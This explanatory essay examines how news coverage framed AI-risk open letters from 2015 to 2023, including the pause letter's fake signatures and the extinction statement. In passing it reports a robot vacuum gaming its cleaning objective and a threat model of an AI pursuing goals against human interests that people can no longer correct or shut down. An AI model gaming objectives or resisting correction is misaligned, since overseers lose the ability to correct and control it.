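# How open letters, industry rebuttals and news coverage frame the debate over AI risk

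## What framing means and how an open letter becomes news

Warnings about dangerous artificial intelligence have often reached the public as open letters. An open letter is a public text, addressed to an institution or to the world, with a list of the people or organisations that endorse it, called signatories. AI researchers and their allies have published such letters since 2015, and many more since 2023, asking for research, a pause in development, laws, or recognition that the danger exists. Companies, investors and trade associations have answered with letters, essays and advertising. Most people never read these texts. They see news reports, in which a reporter has decided what the story is and told it in a headline and a few hundred words.

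The groups in this debate overlap. Safety advocates press for limits, tests or a slower pace because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Some work at AI companies, and hostile critics call them "doomers". AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems do now to workers, minorities or the environment. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), many of these researchers objected to the 2023 letters because the signatories passed over those problems. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models, and some of their leaders also sign warnings about them. Other companies and investors favour open weights, which means releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Governments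 receive many of the letters and also fund, buy and regulate AI. Scholars disagree about how many sides there are. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three camps: concern about existential risk, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); accelerationism, the wish to speed up AI development, represented by the investor Marc Andreessen; and critical scholarship, represented by the Distributed AI Research Institute.

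### Frames, conflict and strategy

In media research, "frame" has a fairly exact meaning. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the matter. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many texts contain only one or two of these. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war picked out a civil war abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels as aggressors and treated US support for the other side as the remedy.

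A writer's omissions can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopt it, because they bring their own ideas.

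*Framing European Politics* (Semetko and Valkenburg, 2000) distinguishes agenda-setting, which affects what issues people think about at all, from framing, which affects how they think and talk about them. The organisers of an open letter may get AI onto every front page and so raise its salience (how important people rank it compared with other issues), while readers come away with an account of the problem that the organisers never gave.

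Two frames are very common in political news. The first is the conflict frame, in which a reporter presents an issue as a struggle between opposed parties and focuses more on who is winning than on who is right. Semetko and Valkenburg measured a slightly narrower version of it in some 2,600 Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around a European summit in 1997. Their coders recorded whether each story reflected disagreement, whether one party reproached another, and whether the story referred to two or more sides. The researchers dropped a further question, about winners and losers, because it did not group with the other three in the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average conflict score was 0.49 for the very serious newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, 0.32 for the more sensationalist *Telegraaf*, and 0.17 for a soft television news programme. Serious outlets, then, routinely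 use the conflict frame to cover politics, though they also carry more politics than the others. The frame also has defenders. *Who's Afraid of Conflict?* points out that conflict is an essential part of democratic decision-making and that the competition of ideas helps citizens choose.

The strategy frame also covers motives and tactics. Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson defined it in their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*, and Jackson (2011), in *Strategic news frames and public policy debates*, quotes the five features they listed: winning and losing as the main concern; the language of war and games; a cast of performers, critics and audience; close attention to style and performance; and heavy use of polls. A reporter using this frame treats a policy position as a move against an opponent and hardly considers it as an attempt to solve a problem. Cappella and Jamieson were thinking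 mostly of elections, but reporters also use the frame outside them. Jackson coded 786 British newspaper articles from the 2003 debate over joining the euro and found roughly equal numbers of strategy and issue stories. Politicians themselves actively supplied strategic material.

Reporters like strategy stories because they are quick to write and need less research than policy stories, as Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2012) note in their review, *The framing of politics as strategy and game*. These stories also let reporters keep some distance from people who are trying to manage the news. That is quite relevant to open letters, which arrive with quotations, people to write about and a news hook already supplied. A reporter who simply repeats what a letter says largely lets its organisers decide the story. Asking who organised it and what they stand to gain gives the reporter more control,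 and sometimes it is the right question. Cappella and Jamieson argued that repeated exposure to strategy coverage makes audiences cynical, but other researchers dispute this.

### When balance misleads

A reporter who tries to be fair to both parties can also create false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. The standard example is climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading US newspapers for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002, found 3,543, and read a sample of 636. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35.29 percent included both views but stressed the human contribution, which was the closest match to what climate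 scientists thought. Only 6.18 percent leaned towards those who doubted the human contribution, so the distortion came mostly from even-handed stories. Boykoff and Boykoff cite a plausible reason, which is that a journalist without the time or training to check a scientific claim can quote an opponent instead.

Boykoff and Boykoff also counted how stories covered what to do about warming. Of 367 stories, 78.20 percent balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and they treated this as bias as well. That is harder to accept, because scientists can settle whether humans warm the planet but can't settle by themselves how much a country should pay to stop it. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, agreed that the newspapers had misrepresented the science but objected that the study conflated scientific findings with judgments about what ought to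 be done.

The objection matters more for AI than it did for climate. Boykoff and Boykoff could measure newspapers against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but there is no comparable consensus on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, says that prominent researchers hold "dramatically different views". So a critic who accuses a newspaper of false balance about AI has to say which claim is at issue and how experts divide on it. Giving equal space to supporters and opponents of a law that would require safety tests is ordinary political reporting, but giving equal space to both sides of a dispute over whether a particular model passed a particular test might well be false balance.

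Reporters can also drop the habit. McAllister and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 17 newspapers in five countries, covering 2005 to 2019. McAllister told Cosmos, in *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, that nine in ten stories accurately represented the science on human causes. Conservative papers were markedly less accurate.

### The letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks, held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–4 January 2015. About 70 researchers came. The organisers invited no reporters, so that people could speak freely. On 11 January, the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the press coverage of it illustrates well how such letters work.

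The open letter made a modest request. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for a pause or a law, or criticise any company. A longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of such research. Its first part covers near-term questions about which jobs machines will take and when, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether states could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and what surveillance does to privacy. It then describes four engineering problems. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly, validity whether they built the right system, security how to keep intruders out, and control whether people can still correct a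 system once it is running. As an example of a validity problem, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and able to empty its own container, dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again endlessly. Russell and colleagues discuss systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks only in the second part, and they do not forecast when or whether such systems will arrive. They argue that a non-negligible chance of building them is enough to justify some modest research now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

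The wording of a letter determines who can sign it. This one referred to reaping the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and left readers to decide what the pitfalls were. A person who feared extinction could sign that, as could someone who feared unemployment or buggy software, or who mainly wanted to show that the field behaves responsibly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the earliest people to warn of extinction, signed it. So did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and the three founders of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed, though by 2023 LeCun was publicly disagreeing with the other two about whether AI could wipe people out. Vaguer wording attracts more signatories, but readers learn less from each name.

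Organisers also choose the order of the names. The institute's list of prominent signatories, as it now stands, begins with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific association; and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. Elon Musk is 37th and the physicist Stephen Hawking 46th. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a launch-day notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, also named the AI scientists first. Anyone reading either list would have taken the letter as its drafters intended, as a statement by AI researchers about their own field.

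When the letter launched, Musk posted it to his 1.44 million Twitter followers. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reported that the two men had issued it themselves. CNET's headline, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, was "Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines". Silicon Republic ran Colm Gorey's (2015) article under the headline "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity", with a picture of the Terminator. The *Independent* gave Griffin's (2015) article a fairly accurate headline, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, but ran it beneath a picture of Hawking and the computers from the film *I, Robot*.

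The BBC News version is more instructive because most of it is sound. Its headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", though nobody had made that pledge. The middle of the story summarizes the letter fairly, including the parts on jobs and infrastructure. But the writer began with Hawking and Musk and ended with Hawking's remark that AI could "spell the end of the human race", which came from an interview the month before and isn't in the letter. Entman wrote in 1993 that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, since a few accurate facts lower down do little to offset the headline, the first sentence and the last.

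Reporters normally look for a reply from the other side, but here they would have had trouble finding one because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had signed the letter. Several headline writers seem to have presented the machines as the opponent instead.

The people behind the letter were unhappy with the coverage. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that its purpose was partly to calm this sort of alarm, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was dismayed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The magazine's writer accused journalists of lying, but later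 had to add an update. Musk had given the institute $10 million for research grants on 15 January (the date comes from the campaign Stop Killer Robots), and in a video he spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer conceded having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The alarmed headlines were therefore wrong about the letter's text, though more accurate about the motives of some of the people around it. The institute seems not to have minded the attention, since its launch post, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists CNET, the BBC and *Popular Science* together as sample coverage.

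Reporters could have written up the letter differently. A news agency headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was close to the letter's text. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), from the University of Washington, opened with the request for research and two of the university's own professors, and named Hawking and Musk last. Like the other outlets, the university led with the signatories its readers would care about.

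### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a named person was willing to stand behind a text on a certain date. The Future of Life Institute (2016) checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review each name. For signatures it marks as verified, it has also contacted the signatory or found a public declaration. These checks confirm who signed but don't establish what that person believes. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) surveyed early signatories of the institute's better-known letter of March 2023. They took it as obvious that even the first few hundred did not all agree with every line or feel certain that AI threatens human existence, and they wanted to know why such people had signed anyway.

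A list of signatures also can't show what experts as a whole think. The 2015 letter had over 70 signatories on its first day and nearly 7,000 by the time the journal *AI Magazine* reprinted it; the institute's page now gives 11,251. Nobody counted the researchers who read the letter and declined to sign, or who never heard of it, so these totals don't show what share of researchers agreed. Only a survey with a known sample can show how opinion divides, and even its results need careful interpretation. In the 2025 survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to take up the subject. A list of respected experts can still refute the claim that no serious expert holds a view, and a dozen signatures are enough for that.

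### One letter, three openings

Imagine a letter in which 400 computer scientists ask their parliament to require outside tests of the most powerful AI models before companies release them. The tests would show whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A trade association says that the tests would cost too much. Parliament votes in nine days. A reporter with the conflict frame in mind might begin:

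> Leading computer scientists and the technology industry clashed on Tuesday over whether companies should have to submit powerful AI models for testing before release.

A reporter interested in the substance might write:

> Companies would have to let outside laboratories check whether their AI models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, under a proposal that 400 computer scientists sent to parliament on Tuesday.

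And for the strategy frame:

> Campaigners for AI rules played their strongest card on Tuesday, nine days before a vote that could go either way, by releasing the signatures of 400 computer scientists.

All three sentences are accurate, but they send the reporter to different people next. After the first, the trade association gets the second paragraph and probably half the space, and readers come away seeing the quarrel as the problem. After the second, the obvious call is to someone who runs such tests, to ask whether they work and what happens when a model fails one. The association's complaint about cost still belongs in that story, as a figure to check. After the third, the reporter calls people who count votes. That sentence would be almost the same if the letter were about an unrelated subject, and biological weapons may never come up in the story.

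## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

The 2015 letter had asked for research, which almost nobody in AI opposed, but in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then the most capable model open to the public, and Microsoft and Google were rushing to release their own chatbots.

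### What the signatories asked for

The pause would have applied to training, the long computation in which a company builds a model from data before anyone can use it. ChatGPT would have stayed online, and everyone could have gone on improving existing systems. The pause would have stopped only the few companies able to build something stronger than GPT-4, a "very small pool of actors" according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check them.

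The letter also called on governments to adopt measures that would have outlasted any pause: new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" presents the dangers as four questions: whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. The first danger was already a problem in 2023 and the last was speculative. The letter doesn't rank the four or give probabilities for them, and a person worried about only one could sign it.

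In the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) pointed out that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute replied in its FAQs that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped the proposal would help build the political will for them.

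The letter had just over 1,000 signatures in the first news reports, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec, writing in May 2023, put the total above 50,000. Their figure may include names that the institute had collected but not checked.

### "Elon Musk and others"

Several outlets had misreported the content of the 2015 letter. In 2023 most reporters got the request roughly right but distorted the story through their choice of whom to name first. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) began both its headline and its first sentence with Musk's name, though the sentence also gave the six months and the GPT-4 threshold correctly. The New York Times ran nearly the same headline, *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), and its opening sentence described "more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including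 Elon Musk" urging labs to pause development of the most advanced systems. The version of the article saved by the tracking site News Sniffer omits the length of the pause.

The opening sentence of The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) was better because it gave both the demand, an immediate pause on "giant" AIs for at least six months, and the reason for it. Within about four hours, the newspaper's editors rewrote the line under the headline. The first version described engineers from DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon raising the alarm, and the second described more than 1,000 AI experts urging delay. The first version showed readers that people inside the companies were among the signatories, which is a rather different story from experts warning about companies.

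Writers also disagreed about how drastic the request was. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) said the signatories wanted labs "to slow down production", which suggests fewer products and misses that the request was about training. *Fortune*'s headline writer made the request sound more drastic, calling it a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." above an article by Kahn that set out the policy requests in detail. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, later complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people thought it banned AI research.

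NHPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023), a story on the website of a New Hampshire radio station, left Musk out of its headline and began its list of confirmed signatories with Yoshua Bengio and Russell. Those two deserved prominence more than most, since the institute's staff had consulted them while writing the letter, whereas ordinary signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Neither the *New York Times* article nor the *Guardian* one mentions Bengio or Russell, though the *Times* mentions Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate.

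Musk belonged in the coverage. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, so readers could reasonably wonder about the motives behind the letter. The institute also used famous names to promote the letter, inviting its newsletter subscribers to join Bengio, Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

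Once Musk came to represent all the signatories, criticism of him could be mistaken for criticism of the letter. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought a pause was a good idea but found the letter vague. He also called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought accountability for its self-driving software. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether labs should train larger models. By July, Musk had started an AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023), which made it even harder to set aside the question of his motives.

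### The false signatures

The institute had sent the letter to reporters under embargo, so they had agreed to hold their stories until a set time. Somebody shared it on social media before the staff were ready to check the names, and impostors got onto the list. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found that the names of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates had appeared near the top before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was especially startling because it seemed to show the head of the leading lab asking his own lab to stop.

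Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, and so did the rapper Ja Rule's. The staff stopped displaying new signatures while they caught up, and posted a notice that they had directly verified the names near the top. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reported fake signatures for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. Within days the story had reached South Korea, where Asia Business Daily published *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

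Reporters found only a handful of false names among more than a thousand, and a Reuters reporter separately confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, had signed. But an open letter's evidence is mostly its list of signatories, and several people working in AI told Gorrell they had little trust in this one.

*Vice* conflated the false signatures with a separate problem, which was that some real signatories had begun to hedge. Better checks can fix false signatures, but not partial disagreement among people who did sign. Mostaque tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, and that he didn't agree with everything in the text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, said that the letter wasn't perfect but the spirit was right. According to the NHPR story, Marcus disagreed with those who feared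 that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control, and had signed out of concern about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals.

### Why the early signatories signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, tried to find out how common that was. For *Why They're Worried*, which they wrote for a course that spring, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions, and spoke directly with 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two forms. Both had statements to rate from 1 to 5, including that an AI moratorium is necessary and that one will happen. The longer form also had open questions, such as why people had signed and what outcome they wanted.

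When they signed, almost none of the respondents had much hope that labs would stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected it. The respondents were more divided on whether they wanted a pause. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher worried about extinction, wanted more than a pause and thought no system stronger than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Others thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

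They signed anyway because they wanted to get someone's attention. Some wanted to reach developers. Reiner thought the letter gave companies cover to be cautious, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Many wanted the public to notice. Baeza-Yates signed partly because he thought the main signatories, whose celebrity distorted the coverage, gave the letter a chance of having an impact.

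The respondents' worries were just as mixed, and included persuasive falsehoods, voice-cloning scams, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, badly paid data labellers in poor countries, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. MIT News quotes Will Knight, who covered the study for *Wired*, as concluding that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". The respondents shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast and that governments shouldn't leave it to the market.

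Only about a quarter of the signatories contacted took part, and those with reservations may have been keener than others to explain themselves. The 37 answers are too few to establish what share of all signatories wanted a pause, but they do show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. A reporter could accurately write that 1,000 people had publicly backed a call for a pause, but not that "a thousand experts fear that AI will end humanity." A critic would also have been wrong to assume that every signatory believed in science fiction.

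Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, defended signing the letter by saying that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so people have to decide whether they support it on balance. Petitions usually work this way, but a legislator reading the list of names can't tell who had reservations, and would have assumed that some signatories supported a demand they thought mistaken.

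The letter's best-known supporters did not expect a pause either. Mollman (2023) reported in June, in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, that Musk had not expected anyone to agree to it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian six months after the letter that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but competition trapped them and "no company can pause alone".

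### Three kinds of critic

LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both signed the 2015 letter, but neither signed this one. LeCun thought it went too far, while Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. AI ethics researchers thought it focused on the wrong problems.

The first work the letter cited on AI's "profound risks" was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harm that large language models do, but the four people who wrote it did not want to be associated with the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the request for watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They were concerned with what was already happening: companies taking artists' work, workers traumatised by filtering the models' output, and synthetic media that reproduces prejudice. They thought talk of "powerful digital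 minds" made matters worse because people who see the machine as the agent stop blaming the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted gig workers, migrants and others whom AI already affects to have a say.

Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories asked about propaganda and jobs, called for liability, and wanted to take decisions away from "unelected tech leaders". But the letter did not mention data workers or the taking of data. The institute answered in its FAQs that it cared about present harms as well and that the two concerns were compatible. They are compatible in principle, but a pause on training the next model would have done nothing for people already harmed by the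 current one, and this is the stronger part of the ethics researchers' objection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, went further and suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

Reuters covered this reply in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The article included an objection from Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, that nobody knew what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, but the headline was again partly about Musk.

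LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposed any pause and explained why in an online discussion in April. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported that Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also opposed the pause. LeCun would accept government regulation of products that reach the public but not of research and development, arguing that nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

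Andrew Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, argued that a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to competition and innovation. He also thought six months would make little difference because human-level AI was decades away. Much of the disagreement is about that timeline. The institute assumed that such systems might come sooner than many people expected, in which case a few months of preparation could matter quite a lot.

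Ng also complained that "AI doomsayers" had done much better than optimists at framing the story. Gebru and colleagues, who held nearly the opposite position, were dismayed by the letter's positive coverage, although Vice had called the letter a huge mess.

Yudkowsky (2023) replied to the letter in *Time* on 29 March, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought they were "asking for too little". He expected superhuman AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learned to make it safe, which he thought could easily take decades. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would track every advanced chip and, as a last resort, bomb any data centre used to break the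 rules.

Of these critics, only LeCun and Ng fit a story of safety advocates against industry. LeCun worked for Meta, Ng ran AI businesses, and both wanted the work to continue. The Center for Data Innovation also fits. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) identifies it as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. The center warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage, and the institute behind the letter replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. Gebru and colleagues opposed both the letter and the companies. Yudkowsky was a safety advocate who thought the letter was too lenient towards the companies. In a postscript, Ng thanked Bender and Narayanan for their work against hype, although Bender wanted much tighter rules for companies like those Ng was defending.

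The companies that would have had to pause hardly took part in the debate. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google gave reporters no comment on the first day. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn it was helpful that people were starting to debate how to make AI safer. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Altman had criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He was objecting to the details more than defending continued development. However, the head of Stability AI and engineers at five large technology companies had signed the letter.

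### After the letter

No lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so for a while the company may have been doing roughly what the signatories asked, for its own reasons. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

Politicians were more responsive, though it is hard to say how much the letter influenced them. In the week it appeared, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. The institute cited both as signs of momentum. In May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman about regulation at a hearing where Marcus also testified. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the hearing would probably have happened without the letter. Reiner thought the letter had slowed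 the companies somewhat, but admitted that nobody could know.

Activists founded Pause AI that spring and named it after the letter's demand. Three years later, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced it to *Fortune* readers as one of the "anti-AI groups" facing questions after an attack on Altman. "Anti-AI" is a broad label for an organisation named after a call for a pause.

The institute has since published more open letters, on licensing AI, on global threats in general and on superintelligence. Other organisers could see how much trouble the March letter's details had caused, particularly its undefined threshold and six-month term. Two months after the March letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that included no call to halt any work. Altman, who had not signed the March letter, signed this one. Goudarzi (2023), reporting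 on the statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it "yet another warning".

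## The May 2023 extinction statement and the charge that warnings serve the companies

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by that day, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics soon argued that such warnings mostly help the companies whose leaders give them.

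### Why one sentence

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a similar explanation in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the *New York Times* report on the statement. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

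The organisers also wanted worried people to speak up. In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". A list of names can correct that belief by showing worried researchers that others, some of them eminent, will say the same thing in public.

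The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. From there it reached the big labs, where some employees signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, which the organisers of the pause letter had not managed to do before their launch.

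Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter in March, but the short May statement drew Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

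In exchange, the organisers gave up most of what Entman would count as a frame. The signatories named a problem and judged that it deserved priority, but they gave no cause and no remedy beyond "mitigating". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two main routes to extinction in the literature. In one, accidents or malicious people do the damage, for instance when AI helps someone make a lethal pathogen. In the other, an AI system adopts goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer correct it or turn it off. The two routes call for different remedies. Keeping a dangerous model away from the public might stop someone from using it to make a pathogen, but it wouldn't help if the model were already out of control inside the lab. Because the statement didn't specify a cause or a detailed remedy, people who wanted to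 close the labs could sign it alongside lab heads who intended to keep them running.

Even the comparison with nuclear war was ambiguous. The signatories compared priorities, and a government can give two dangers high priority without thinking them equally likely or bad. But the headline on the center's press release put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the dangers themselves. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, was responding to something like this stronger comparison when she called the claim of an extinction risk "BS" and pointed to global warming and nuclear weapons as "real, existing risks".

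Politicians who quoted the sentence could propose their own remedy. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it and said his government was looking at it carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. As ANSA (2023) reported, she then called for a global panel of scientists, tech firms and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Altman already favoured government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. The sentence was compatible with both a panel and licences, so a signatory who wanted neither could not cite it against them.

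### The executives in the first line

The center's press release began with "distinguished AI scientists" and put the executives second. Most journalists put the executives first. Roose opened with "a group of industry leaders" warning about the technology they were building, and named the three chief executives in the third paragraph, before Hinton and Bengio. The German broadcaster DW left the scientists out of its headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). IT Brew (2023) wrote that the statement read "like a who's who of corporate leaders". O'Brien's Associated Press story was more balanced, beginning with "scientists and tech industry leaders", though it named Altman before Hinton.

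This was a defensible choice, because professors had been warning about AI for years, whereas it is odd for the head of a company to tell the public that his industry's product might kill everyone. Roose called it an "unusual position". But the choice affected how readers judged the warning, because executives have much more to gain or lose from public opinion of AI than most professors do. The emphasis lasted. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) described the statement as an open letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They were among its hundreds of signatories, but a non-profit had published it.

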